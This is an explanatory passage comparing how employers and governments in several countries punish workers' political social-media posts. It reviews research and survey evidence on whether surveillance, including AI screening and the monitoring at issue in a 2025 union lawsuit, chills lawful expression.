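Michaela Banerji worked for Australia's immigration department and used an anonymous Twitter account to criticize its policies, its staff and politicians from both main parties. She posted more than 9,000 tweets, nearly all outside working hours. The department identified her and dismissed her in 2013 for breaking the public service code of conduct. She claimed compensation for a psychological condition caused by the dismissal. Her claim depended on whether the dismissal was reasonable. She argued it was unreasonable because it violated the freedom of political communication that courts find implied in Australia's constitution.

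In Comcare v Banerji (2019), all seven judges of the High Court, the country's highest, ruled against her. They explained that the implied freedom limits what laws Parliament may pass but isn't a personal right to speak. Parliament could require public servants to behave in a way that keeps the service apolitical, especially since the law allowed penalties lighter than dismissal. Her anonymity didn't change the result, because an anonymous author may be identified later, which would then damage the service. By this reasoning, better account-matching software strengthens the case for punishing anonymous posts, since it makes identification more likely.

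In June 2025 an Australian Federal Court judge found that the ABC, the country's public broadcaster, had ended Antoinette Lattouf's employment for reasons that included her political opinions. The ABC had hired her in December 2023 to present a Sydney radio program for five days. Complaints about her views on Israel began almost immediately. She then shared a Human Rights Watch post on Instagram about starvation as a weapon of war in Gaza, and the ABC took her off the air after three of the five days. The judge awarded her A$70,000 in compensation and later fined the ABC A$150,000.

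The two cases had different outcomes mainly because they raised different legal questions. Lattouf could rely on the Fair Work Act, which forbids dismissing someone because of a political opinion and makes the employer prove that the opinion wasn't a reason. Banerji asked the court to limit a law that imposed a special duty on public servants. The facts also helped Lattouf. The ABC said she had ignored an instruction not to post about the war, but the judge found that a manager had only advised her to avoid controversial posts. The ABC also hadn't given her a proper chance to defend herself.

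Australian employers can still enforce clear rules despite Lattouf's victory. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against Gary Rumble, a lawyer whose firm had dismissed him after he criticized the government in the media. The court accepted that the firm had dismissed him for repeatedly breaking its media policy, not for his opinions. A written policy can therefore sometimes allow an employer to punish speech that it otherwise could not, which makes it especially important how the policy is worded and whether the employer applies it honestly.

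### Canada

About 30% of Canadian workers have a union contract, which normally allows dismissal only for just cause. If the employer and the union disagree, an arbitrator decides. For conduct outside work, arbitrators still use a test from a 1967 decision about a company called Millhaven Fibres. The employer has to show at least one of the following:

- The conduct harmed the employer's reputation or product.
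- The worker can no longer do the job properly.
- Colleagues refuse to work with the person, or are reluctant or unable to.
- The worker committed a serious crime that damages the reputation of the employer and its staff.
- The conduct makes it hard for the employer to run the business.

Arbitrators then consider whether dismissal is too harsh, given the worker's record and any apology. In 2014 an arbitrator upheld the dismissal of one Toronto firefighter for a series of offensive tweets about women and others, but reinstated another with a short suspension. Both had embarrassed the fire service, so the outcomes differed largely because of what each had posted and how he responded when his employer confronted him.

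Private messages can also be grounds for discipline if they affect colleagues. Metrolinx, an Ontario transit agency, dismissed five bus drivers after a sexist conversation about coworkers in a WhatsApp group. An arbitrator ordered the agency to take them back, partly because the woman at the center of the case hadn't filed a complaint and the men had used their own phones. In 2025 Ontario's highest court agreed with a lower court that the arbitrator had been wrong. An employer has to investigate possible harassment even if the victim doesn't complain, and messages sent in a private chat can still reach the workplace.

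Workers without a union usually have weaker protection. In most provinces a private employer can dismiss them without a reason if it gives enough notice or pay. Human rights laws are then their main safeguard. These laws protect political belief or something similar in British Columbia, Quebec, Manitoba and the four Atlantic provinces, but not in Ontario or Alberta. In 2016 British Columbia's human rights tribunal found that Victoria's police department had discriminated on the basis of political belief against David Bratzer, an officer who campaigned off duty for legalizing drugs, by restricting some of his public appearances.

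Banks, airlines and some other industries follow federal law instead. It protects most of their non-union employees from unjust dismissal after a year's service, but the federal human rights law doesn't cover political belief.

### Punishment by the state in Turkey

Turkey's government fired Melike for her likes but didn't prosecute her. Other Turkish workers have faced criminal charges over posts. Voorhoof (2021), in *European Court of Human Rights*, describes the case of Üçdağ, an imam and therefore a public employee in Turkey. A court convicted him of spreading propaganda for a terrorist organization because of two Facebook posts and sentenced him to more than 18 months in prison. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated his rights because its courts hadn't adequately explained why the posts were propaganda.

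Prosecutors can also use posts as evidence of another crime. The journalist Tuncer Çetinkaya went to jail before trial on suspicion of belonging to the movement that the Turkish government blames for the July 2016 coup attempt. Almost ten years later, in June 2026, the European Court of Human Rights held that his Facebook posts criticizing the authorities were protected speech and not evidence of terrorism, according to Sud.ua's *A journalist can criticize the authorities on Facebook* (2026).

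After the coup attempt, Turkey also dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by emergency decree, without individual hearings. The authorities counted social media activity, bank deposits and union membership among the signs of disloyalty. It isn't clear how many people lost their jobs mainly because of their posts.

When the state punishes a post, nobody has to show that it harmed an employer. Melike could argue that no teacher or parent had complained, but that argument is little use against a charge of terrorist propaganda. A wrong flag is also much more dangerous, because a prosecutor who misreads a quotation may put someone in prison, while a bank that makes the same mistake may deny them a job.

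### One post in five countries

Suppose Denise has worked for three years in the call center of a large private bank. On an account that only her 150 friends can see, she calls the prime minister a liar and his voters idiots. She doesn't mention the bank, and the post breaks no law. A friend sends the bank a screenshot, but no customer complains. In a second version of the case, Denise is applying for the job when the bank receives the screenshot. The table shows the likely result if the bank acts because of the post.

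| Country | Denise is an employee | Denise is an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | She would probably win a claim for unfair dismissal, because the bank can show almost no harm. | She probably has no claim, since an insult to politicians and voters is unlikely to count as a protected belief. Northern Ireland protects political opinion. |
| Germany | The dismissal would almost certainly be invalid. | She probably has no claim. The equality law covers religion and comprehensive worldviews, but not ordinary political opinions. |
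| France | The dismissal would be void if her political opinion was the reason. | The same ban on political discrimination protects her. |
| Australia | She could claim unfair dismissal, or dismissal because of a political opinion. | It depends on the state. Victoria protects political belief, but New South Wales doesn't. |
| Canada | With or without a union, she would probably win her job back or compensation, because federal law protects bank employees from unjust dismissal. | She probably has no claim, since the federal human rights law that covers banks doesn't protect political belief. At most other employers in British Columbia, provincial law would protect her. |

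In the United States, a private bank could usually dismiss or reject her unless a state law protected the post.

French applicants have the strongest protection on paper. Employers may ask them only for information directly connected to the job, and refusing to hire someone because of political opinions is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. An applicant who presents facts suggesting discrimination can make the employer prove that it had another reason, but an ordinary rejection letter won't contain those facts.

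The gap between the protection of employees and applicants is widest in Germany, where a post that poses little risk to an employee's job may lead an employer to reject an applicant, who may have no remedy. Even applicants who suffer discrimination on a protected ground can't force the employer to hire them. If they wouldn't have been hired even without the discrimination, their compensation for it is at most three months' pay. The bank's search may breach data protection law, but that is a separate claim.

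### Why applicants have less protection

The European Court of Human Rights once distinguished sharply between getting a job and keeping one. In 1986 it ruled against two German teachers who had lost probationary posts because of their political activities, one on the far left and one on the far right. It treated both cases as disputes about access to the civil service, which the Convention doesn't guarantee. In 1995 it ruled by ten votes to nine for Dorothea Vogt, a German teacher dismissed from a permanent post for her work in the Communist Party.

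The distinction has since become less clear. In 2020 the court ruled for a Slovenian whom the justice ministry had refused to appoint as a court expert, partly because of critical writing on his blog. But that ruling concerned a public appointment, and an applicant to a private company would first need a national law that covers hiring.

Britain has such a law, and Felix Ngole's case shows how hard it is to use. Touchstone, a charity in Leeds, offered him a job supporting mental health patients as they left hospital. According to Littler, an employment law firm, the charity had trouble with his references and searched for him online. It found news stories about old Facebook posts in which he called homosexuality a sin, and withdrew the offer. After he objected, the charity interviewed him again and confirmed its decision.

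A tribunal found in 2024 that the first withdrawal was discriminatory but that the second interview and the final refusal were lawful. Ngole had a protected religious belief, and the charity served gay and trans patients who might be in crisis. According to Law & Religion UK's *Conservative religious views on sexuality and direct discrimination in employment* (2026), an appeal judge agreed in February 2026 that the charity could ask how he would treat such patients. But the judge questioned its reliance on the fear that other people would discover his beliefs, and told the tribunal to reconsider the final refusal. The tribunal must examine each of the charity's reasons separately and decide whether his belief was part of any of them.

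Ngole could bring this case because the charity had offered him the job before the search, so he knew that it had wanted to hire him and what it then found. If it had searched before the first interview, he might have been rejected without learning that it had found the news stories. Screening only after a conditional offer therefore gives applicants better evidence and reduces the number of people an employer screens. Employers that want to avoid lawsuits have an incentive to search early, because that leaves less evidence.

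## Studies of whether surveillance deters expression

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful expression because they expect someone to watch or punish them. If Denise writes an angry post about her landlord but deletes it before posting because a future employer might find it, the prospect of screening has chilled her speech, even though no employer has done anything to her and no one else will see what she wrote.

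Silence counts as chilling only if the speech was lawful and the person would have said it unwatched. Other kinds of silence look the same from outside. A man who decides not to threaten his ex-wife because the police might see the message has been deterred from a crime, as the law intends. Someone who doesn't tell a friend that her wedding dress was ugly is being tactful, and would probably keep quiet with nobody else listening. When a platform deletes a post, the writer has already spoken, so that post was not chilled.

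Chilling can also be partial. A worker might soften a post, move it to a private group or publish it under a nickname. A study that counts public posts would not detect the softening and might record the private or nicknamed post as silence.

### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes two accounts of why people hold back from speaking. In the older one, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people avoid even lawful speech if it comes close to something punishable, because they fear legal penalties and don't trust the legal system to recognize their innocence.

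Even a small risk of punishment can be enough to deter expression. Suppose Denise thinks that a joke has a one in 1,000 chance of costing her a job worth $40,000 to her. The expected cost is $40, which is more than most jokes are worth to the person telling them. Screening errors add to the risk, so someone who expects software to misread harmless jokes has a reason to avoid those too.

The other account comes from Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, who compares surveillance to pollution. People who know that someone is collecting their information worry about leaks, embarrassment or a label such as "deviant", even if they expect no penalty, so they adjust to what seems normal. Penney has since centered his own theory of chilling effects on this pressure to conform.

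The accounts lead to different predictions:

| | Fear of punishment | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Speech most affected | Anything close to what someone might punish | Anything that seems unusual or unpopular |
| People most affected | Those with the most to lose | Those who think they are in the minority |
| If nobody is ever punished | The effect should fade | The effect can last |
| What would reduce it | Clear rules, fewer errors and a fair appeal | Less watching |

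A worker who expects screening could hold back out of fear of punishment, a wish for privacy, or both. An employer that publishes a short list of forbidden content might reassure workers who fear punishment but do little for those who don't want their manager to read about their divorce.

### Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures

On June 6, 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency. The documents described mass collection of data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had already been going on, but now many more people knew about it, so researchers could compare behavior before and after the news.

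Penney counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million before the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterward.

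A simple average can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted a trend line to the months on each side of June 2013 and found an immediate drop of more than 30%. Much of the variation came from one article, on Hamas, which drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, during the war in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. When Penney excluded that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and traffic rose before June 2013 but fell afterward. The change in trend was not statistically significant when the article was included, so the evidence that the effect lasted depends on excluding it.

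All of English Wikipedia also lost about 15% of its views in June 2013. Penney subtracted this and attributed the remaining 10 percentage points or so to something specific to terrorism articles. He also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with 23 on domestic security agencies, which he expected to worry readers less. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 25%, and views of the security articles fell by 7%. But the 7% figure comes from a model that corrects for how much each month's traffic resembles the previous month's. Without this correction, views of the security articles fell by about 20%, so the contrast was much weaker.

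Yet Another Iteration's *Chilling Effect Resulting from Mass Surveillance* (2021), a blog post that reproduces part of the study, gives more reason for doubt. It finds the same sharp drop, but no statistically significant change in trend. In its monthly figures, views of the terrorism articles had already fallen 16% between March and May 2013, before Snowden's documents appeared. From April to July, views fell 33% for the terrorism articles and 39% for the comparison articles. The post's model still finds a larger drop for the terrorism articles, but it counts raw views, and those articles started with more than three times as many views as the comparison articles.

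The post then used software to find the most likely break in the data, without giving it the date of the disclosures. The best estimate was around May 2013, with a plausible range from late summer 2012 to July 2013. That range includes the disclosures but also nearly a year of other events.

Some readers probably avoided these articles because of the news. But traffic to other articles also fell, and the decline started too early for surveillance to explain all of it. The chilling effect could be about 10% or much smaller.

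### Searches that might cause trouble

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) provides stronger evidence. Marthews and Tucker collected weekly Google data for 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list, some were embarrassing, and others were among the year's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures such as how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend.

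After the disclosures, searches for terms rated above average for risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other searches, on an index whose average was 13. Marthews and Tucker describe this as a fall of roughly 10%, but the size is uncertain. A year earlier, in a summary included in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker had put the American fall at around 5%. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) calls a press report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

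Marthews and Tucker checked several other explanations. Searches for sensitive terms did not fall similarly after the same date in 2012, which makes a seasonal cause unlikely. The result also held after they accounted for the amount of news about Snowden in each country. In the United States, the fall was about as large in the first five weeks as over the rest of the year, so it didn't fade before 2014.

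The data still have weaknesses. Google publishes an index rather than the number of searches, so a 10% fall could mean that everyone searched slightly less or that a few people stopped completely. The raters considered most terms harmless. Even the Homeland Security terms scored only 1.62 out of 5 for trouble with the government, partly because the list includes words like "agriculture". Marthews, who runs the advocacy group Digital Fourth, expected to find an effect, while Tucker expected none.

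Americans reduced searches that might interest the government but not those that might cause trouble with a friend, which fits fear of punishment better than a general pressure to conform. In the other ten countries, both kinds of search fell. Penney, by contrast, concludes that conformity explains his results better. The 415 people who rated the topics for him thought it fairly unlikely that reading about them would lead to trouble, but said they would be more likely to avoid the topics if they knew the government was watching. For al-Qaeda, the average scores were 2.20 out of 5 for trouble and 2.84 for avoidance. However, the raters weren't the people whose visits he had counted.

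### Experiments on speaking out

While the Wikipedia and Google studies measured what people read and searched for, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), a communication researcher at Wayne State University, tested willingness to speak. She reminded some participants of government surveillance and showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. They then said how willing they would be to respond publicly, what they thought of the airstrikes and what they believed most Americans thought.

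Elizabeth Stoycheff's study builds on an older theory called the spiral of silence. People are less likely to state a political view publicly when they think the majority disagrees, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. Others then hear the view less often and may think it is rarer than it is.

Stoycheff found that surveillance could strengthen this tendency. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, participants who supported surveillance spoke up more when they thought they were in the majority and less when they thought they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated surveillance showed a similar but weaker pattern. These two groups made up most of the sample. People who approve of surveillance presumably don't expect it to hurt them, so their silence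 is easier to explain by conformity than by fear.

The study had only 255 participants. If half of them received the reminder, the experiment could reliably detect an overall difference only if it was fairly large, about a third of a standard deviation or more. Comparisons between people with different attitudes to surveillance used even smaller groups. Participants also said what they would do about one post on one subject, and few had any reason to fear consequences. In a 2019 follow-up, Stoycheff and colleagues reported that surveillance discouraged lawful political activity as well as illegal acts, but they again relied on stated intentions.

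Fewer experiments have tested monitoring by AI, and the best known involve tasks and assessments rather than social media posts. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, told participants that either a person or an AI system was monitoring their work. Those who thought an AI was watching felt less free and came up with fewer ideas, but also criticized the monitoring more. In 2025, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse reported that people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional, which looks more like conformity than silence.

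These results don't show whether people post less when they expect a language model to read everything they write. An AI reader could have a stronger effect than a human one because it never overlooks an old post. It could also have a weaker effect, because many people would be less embarrassed if software read about their divorce than if a manager did.

### What people say they do

Surveys usually find larger chilling effects than behavioral studies do. Penney cites a 2013 survey by PEN, a writers' organization, in which 28% of American writers said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. In a later Pew Research Center survey, 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance programs said they had changed how they used technology. PEN campaigns for free expression, and writers who worry about surveillance may have been more likely to answer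 its survey.

In another Pew survey, 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA programs in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them there, according to The Week's *Poll*. Surveillance is only one possible reason for the gap. Many people dislike arguing about politics in front of colleagues and relatives, and users in the survey who thought their online friends disagreed with them were more reluctant to post.

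For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney asked 1,212 American internet users in March 2014 how they would react to a vague law against online bullying, surveillance by the government or a company, a legal notice about something they had posted, and a friend receiving such a notice. Government surveillance and the personal legal notice discouraged the most activity, but even the friend's notice had some effect. Younger people and women were more likely than others to hold back and less likely to take steps to defend themselves.

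Unexpectedly, the bullying law seemed to make women more willing to share things online, perhaps because they expected less abuse. A rule that deters some people from speaking can therefore encourage others, so a study that counts only those who hold back will overstate the overall loss of speech. Employers who act against staff for harassing colleagues online could see the same effect.

The respondents were all predicting how they would react to imagined situations. They probably exaggerated in every case, though not necessarily by the same amount, so their answers are more useful for comparing causes than for estimating how much speech is lost.

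Most research on chilling effects concerns a law, a scandal or an arrest. In *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*, Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022) consider what happens when companies and governments collect data all the time. In their model, a person who becomes more aware of this collection thinks communicating online is more likely to have bad consequences, and so likes it less, intends to do it less and finally does it less. Each new scandal revives the awareness, so people could gradually feel free to say less even if they react only slightly to each one.

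This theory comes with a proposal for testing it, but it doesn't establish that such a decline has happened. It fits continuous monitoring well, because a worker who gets a yearly reminder that the employer scans public posts would experience something like the repeated shocks in the model.

### Evidence that people carry on as before

Other research suggests that most people hardly reacted to Snowden's disclosures. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014, using records of searches on Microsoft's Bing, web browsing, browser settings and the use of privacy tools.

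Interest in privacy rose briefly and then faded. In the first week, the share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, whereas searches for the newborn Prince George rose by 1.5 points on the day of his birth. Visits to Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but were back to normal by the fifth week. Use of Tor, a system for browsing anonymously, grew by up to 10%, or only about 15,000 people. News coverage stayed heavy, so a drop in coverage doesn't explain the loss of interest.

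Preibusch used daily and weekly records of real behavior, which are better evidence than a survey. His browsing data came from people who had agreed to share their history and may therefore have cared less about privacy than average. The more important limitation is that he measured whether people sought information about privacy or took steps to protect it, not whether they avoided sensitive subjects. Avoiding a subject takes no effort or technical skill, so someone can decide not to look up bombs without searching for "privacy" or installing Tor. So his results and Marthews and Tucker's could both be right.

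Punishment can even increase dissent. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for their online speech. They analyzed Google searches and more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017. The prisoners criticized the government less after their release, but their Twitter followers criticized it more, including by calling for regime change, and other prominent critics kept criticizing it. The arrests also drew attention to the prisoners and their causes.

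This is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that a visible punishment frightens everyone who sees it. Still, people who follow a dissident are already unusually interested in dissent, and the study couldn't count people who had never dared to post. The backlash also depended on the public knowing who was in prison and why. When an employer quietly rejects an applicant over a post, the public has no one to rally around, and even the applicant may not know the reason.

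### Why silence is hard to measure

Deleted drafts and unspoken thoughts leave no public record. Researchers have to compare what people said with what they would have said without surveillance, which nobody can observe. Solove points out, in a passage that Penney quotes, that anyone could claim an effect if people's word were enough to show that surveillance silenced them, but that proof would often be impossible to provide if it were required. American courts have struggled with the same problem when deciding whether chilled speech counts as an injury.

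Asking people directly doesn't solve this. Many people say they value privacy but freely give away personal information, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Survey answers about self-censorship could be wrong in either direction, since people can exaggerate their caution or fail to notice an old habit.

Behavioral records avoid that problem but have others. A study of the Snowden disclosures measures the effect of learning more about surveillance. Someone who had kept quiet since 2005 because they assumed the government was watching wouldn't change in June 2013, so the study would miss them. It also lacks a proper comparison group, because the news reached nearly everyone at once.

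Measuring total activity can also hide a real effect. Suppose 2% of people's posts concern politics and surveillance reduces those posts by 10%. The total number of posts falls by only 0.2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation. Researchers therefore choose sensitive topics in advance, but their results then depend on which topics they choose. For example, researchers who track only terrorism keywords would not detect that people had stopped writing about their depression.

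People may also switch services instead of censoring themselves. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, gained users after the disclosures but had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013. Even this small shift could explain some of the fall in sensitive searches on Google if people switched only for those searches, which are a tiny share of the total.

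Finally, reading and searching differ from speaking, although a person who reads less about a subject may have less to say about it. A search is normally private, while a post is meant for others to see. People already consider their audience when they post, which could make them less sensitive to one more watcher. But a post carries a name and can stay online for decades, so the writer has more to fear from it.

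### How much, for whom, and whether it applies to employers

The behavioral studies support a modest effect at most. After one of the most widely reported surveillance stories in history, searches for sensitive terms fell by perhaps 5% to 10%. Views of sensitive Wikipedia articles fell more than other traffic, by between almost nothing and 10%. Survey figures of 25% or more count everyone who changed their behavior at all, so the loss of expression could be much smaller. None of the studies reliably estimates the percentage of lawful posts that people never wrote.

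In their review *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker argue that the studies allow governments to stop asking whether surveillance has a chilling effect and start discussing what to do about it. The search data partly support this, but the Wikipedia evidence is too fragile, and Stoycheff's sample too small, to settle whether surveillance chills speech.

An average of 5% or 10% can also hide large differences between people. People a government has already punished seem to change the most, as in Saudi Arabia. In Penney's survey, the reaction was stronger among women and younger people, and in Stoycheff's experiment, it depended on whether people thought they were in the minority. If surveillance mainly silences minority views, even a small reduction in total speech could noticeably narrow the range of opinions people hear.

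Employer screening could have a larger chilling effect than NSA surveillance. Very few people expect to go to prison for reading Wikipedia, but hundreds of Americans lost jobs or faced discipline over comments about Charlie Kirk. Employers can also punish speech that the government must tolerate. Screening also examines a particular person, and Marthews and Tucker explain in their review that openly watching one individual sends a stronger signal of interest than collecting everyone's data.

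Other differences suggest that screening by employers deters expression less. Most screening covers public posts, so workers can still read and search freely, and can move a conversation to a private chat. Workers who don't know their employer screens posts have no reason to hold back because of it. Someone with a secure job or rare skills may not care what an employer thinks.

The general studies offer little direct evidence about surveillance by employers. Penney's 2017 survey found government surveillance among the strongest deterrents, but its questions about private surveillance concerned companies collecting data, not an employer reading posts. Marthews and Tucker asked raters which search terms might cause trouble with an employer, and searches for those terms also fell after June 2013, including in the United States. But they tested this rating separately from the one for trouble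 with the government, and some searches, such as one about explosives, could alarm both a boss and the police. The fall therefore doesn't show that people were thinking about their employers.

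## What workers do when they expect to be watched

People who expect an employer to search their posts can delete them, restrict who sees them, move to an account under another name or stop posting. A nurse who limits her holiday photographs to friends can still share them, but if she withholds a post about unsafe staffing because her hospital might see it, the public loses information. Most studies of workers rely on what people say they did or would do, and few distinguish between restricting personal posts and withholding information that matters to the public.

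### Surveys of applicants and employees

Hiding and deleting posts was common long before AI screening. In a 2011 survey of 2,277 American adults, the Pew Research Center found that 58% of people with a social networking profile kept their main one private, and 44% had deleted comments from it. A year later, 57% of American teenagers who used the internet told Pew they had decided not to post something because it might reflect badly on them in the future. These figures don't show how many people had employers in mind, rather than universities or current, former or future partners.

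People also abandon posts for reasons unrelated to work. In 2012, Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer tracked 3.9 million Facebook users for 17 days and found that about 71% typed something at least once without posting it within ten minutes. In almost any group surveyed, then, a large share of people will say they have held back a post at some point.

Few surveys ask about jobs directly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, surveyed 2,000 Americans in July 2020. Of those with jobs, 32% worried about losing their job or missing career opportunities if their political opinions became known, with similar shares among liberals and conservatives. The question didn't measure whether workers stayed silent, and it wasn't limited to online speech. In the same survey, 62% said the political climate kept them from saying things they believed because others might find them offensive. That figure isn't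 evidence that people feared their employers, because the question was about giving offense.

FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, surveyed 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges in 2024. About 23% worried about losing their jobs because someone might misunderstand something they had said or done, even though university teachers have some of the strongest job protection in America. The question covered lectures and conversations as well as posts.

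None of these surveys shows how many workers held back a lawful post because of screening. A better survey would ask people whether they had decided not to publish a particular post in the past month, whether they did so because of an employer, and whether they shared it privately instead.

Deleting posts also makes screening less useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have threatened someone online, and ten of them delete the threats before applying. Software that finds 90% of the threats still online will catch only nine of the 20, and the ten who deleted theirs will look as safe as applicants who never threatened anyone.

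### Experiments on screening

Stoughton, Thompson and Meade published the best-known experiments on applicants' reactions in 2015 in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*. In the first, 175 people went through a realistic hiring process in which the employer reviewed some applicants' social networking pages. In the second, 208 people rated a simulated process. In both, people who were screened felt that the employer had invaded their privacy, which made them less attracted to the organization. In the second study, they also said they were more likely to sue. Getting the job didn't make the screening seem fairer.

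Screening may therefore drive away some applicants, including good ones with other offers. But the researchers measured attitudes and intentions, not whether anyone deleted a post or turned down a real job. These can differ, since many people who resent a drug test still take it.

Nicolas Roulin came closer to measuring self-censorship in a 2014 study. He reported that people could become less likely to say they would post inappropriate content after being told that employers use social networking sites to select staff. If they followed through, employers would see fewer photographs of them drunk but would learn little about how much they drank.

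No published experiment seems to have told a random selection of workers about real screening and compared their posts with those of colleagues who were not told. A large employer that was introducing screening anyway could announce it at its workplaces in a random order. Researchers could then count posts by each workplace's staff, although they would also need to ask volunteers about their private accounts.

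### The unions' survey

The largest recent set of figures on workers comes from a lawsuit. On October 16, 2025, three unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over their monitoring of visa holders and permanent residents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders' Online Speech* (2025). The unions are the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the United Auto Workers (UAW), which has about 120,000 members in higher education. EFF, the digital rights group that represents them, says in its case summary, *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), that the government uses AI to find and punish people whose views it dislikes.

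The unions argue that officials have publicly threatened noncitizens and carried out some of the threats. In October 2025, for example, the State Department announced that it had revoked six people's visas over comments about Charlie Kirk. The government denies that it runs a single surveillance program. It says the unions have combined statements and actions by several agencies, which use different technology for different purposes. It also says that most permanent residents face social media checks only when they apply for an immigration benefit.

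The unions describe monitoring of millions of people, but the only official count they cite is the 12,502 individual social media checks that the immigration service completed in the 2025 fiscal year. That count may leave out automated scans and checks by other agencies. The effect on speech depends more on what people believe about the monitoring than on how many accounts the government reads.

Each union surveyed its members. United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the results, which cover only respondents who had heard of the monitoring before the survey. The figures for "everyone else" come from subtracting the noncitizens from the totals.

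| | UAW | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who responded | Over 1,000 | 223 | 1,655 |
| Already aware of the monitoring | 770 | 126 | 1,008 |
| Changed their social media activity because of it | 471 (61.2%) | 41 (32.5%) | 332 (32.9%) |
| Noncitizens who did so | 217 of 257 (84.4%) | 4 of 9 (44.4%) | 43 of 54 (79.6%) |
| Everyone else who did so | 254 of 513 (49.5%) | 37 of 117 (31.6%) | 289 of 954 (30.3%) |
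| Refrained from posting | 384 | 33 | 274 |
| Removed posts | 178 | 14 | 111 |
| Made a public account private | 124 | 10 | 79 |
| Deleted an account | 122 | 16 | 89 |
| Separated an account from their identity | 87 | 9 | 44 |

Members of all three unions held back from posting much more often than they deleted an account or made one private. Counting deleted accounts would therefore miss most of the effect. The changes most often involved criticism of the Trump administration, followed by criticism of Israel's government or support for Palestinians.

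Some people made their accounts more visible instead. The State Department tells applicants for student and exchange visas to set their profiles to public. Among UAW respondents, 27 had made a private account public, 22 of them because they feared government action if they didn't. All but one of the 27 had also limited access to what they said online, so an official might see a public profile with little in it. An employer that treats a thin profile as suspicious could likewise push applicants to keep a public account full of harmless posts for show and a private one for everything else.

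Noncitizens made up a third of the UAW respondents but 5% of the AFT's. If the AFT's respondents had included the same share of noncitizens as the UAW's, about 47% of them would have changed their activity instead of 33%. This difference therefore explains about half of the gap between the two unions. The rest may reflect differences in age, workplace or who chose to answer.

### How far to trust the survey

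The unions used the survey to support their own lawsuit, so they had a reason to want high figures. They first asked members whether they were aware of "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media," a label that treats the main disputed fact as settled. A neutral survey would have asked whether people had changed what they posted and only then asked why.

The people who answered probably weren't typical of union members. About one in 1,000 of the UAW's nearly one million active and retired members responded. Even if only its members in higher education had received the survey, fewer than one in 100 answered. Someone who has just deleted five years of posts has more reason to answer a survey than someone who never thought about monitoring. The percentages also exclude respondents who hadn't heard of the monitoring. Including them lowers the share of AFT respondents who changed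 their activity from 33% to 20%.

Across the three unions, 844 people, 264 of them noncitizens, said they had changed what they did online. This is good evidence that the monitoring affected hundreds of union members, but weak evidence of the share of all members affected.

The government objected that most of the UAW members who changed their behavior were citizens, whom the monitoring doesn't target, and suggested that they had misunderstood it. These citizens may have been protecting other people. Of the 471 UAW members, 453 said they feared immigration scrutiny of themselves or of people they knew, and 275 of those worried about international students. A citizen who tags a foreign colleague in a photograph of a protest could expose that colleague. Screening by employers could similarly affect people who aren't being screened, if they stop tagging friends who are looking for work.

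The threat in this case is also more severe than losing a job. A dismissed citizen can look for other work, but a foreign graduate student who loses a visa may lose a job, a degree and a home in the same week, and may be detained. The effect is probably smaller on workers who fear only dismissal, but it might not be, because people might think dismissal much more likely than deportation.

Self-censorship can itself hurt a worker's job prospects, as it did in one reported case. A CWA member with permanent residence deleted an X account because it contained too many posts to check, and made private an Instagram account with many followers. People in that member's field find work through their online portfolios.

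### Can a court hear a case about chilled speech?

An American federal court can hear a case only if the person suing has suffered an injury or faces one soon, a requirement called standing. This is hard to show when the injury is self-censorship, because nobody has punished the speaker yet.

The leading case is Laird v. Tatum (1972). In the late 1960s, the US Army expected to be called in during riots, so it gathered information about protests and other political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings. Activists sued, arguing that the surveillance discouraged lawful protest. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" wasn't enough without a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm.

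Another difficulty for the activists was that their own lawyer had conceded they were "not people, obviously, who are cowed and chilled". People willing to sue the army are poor examples of those it has frightened, because frightened people tend not to sue. The unions avoided this problem by suing on behalf of their members and describing more than 20 of them anonymously.

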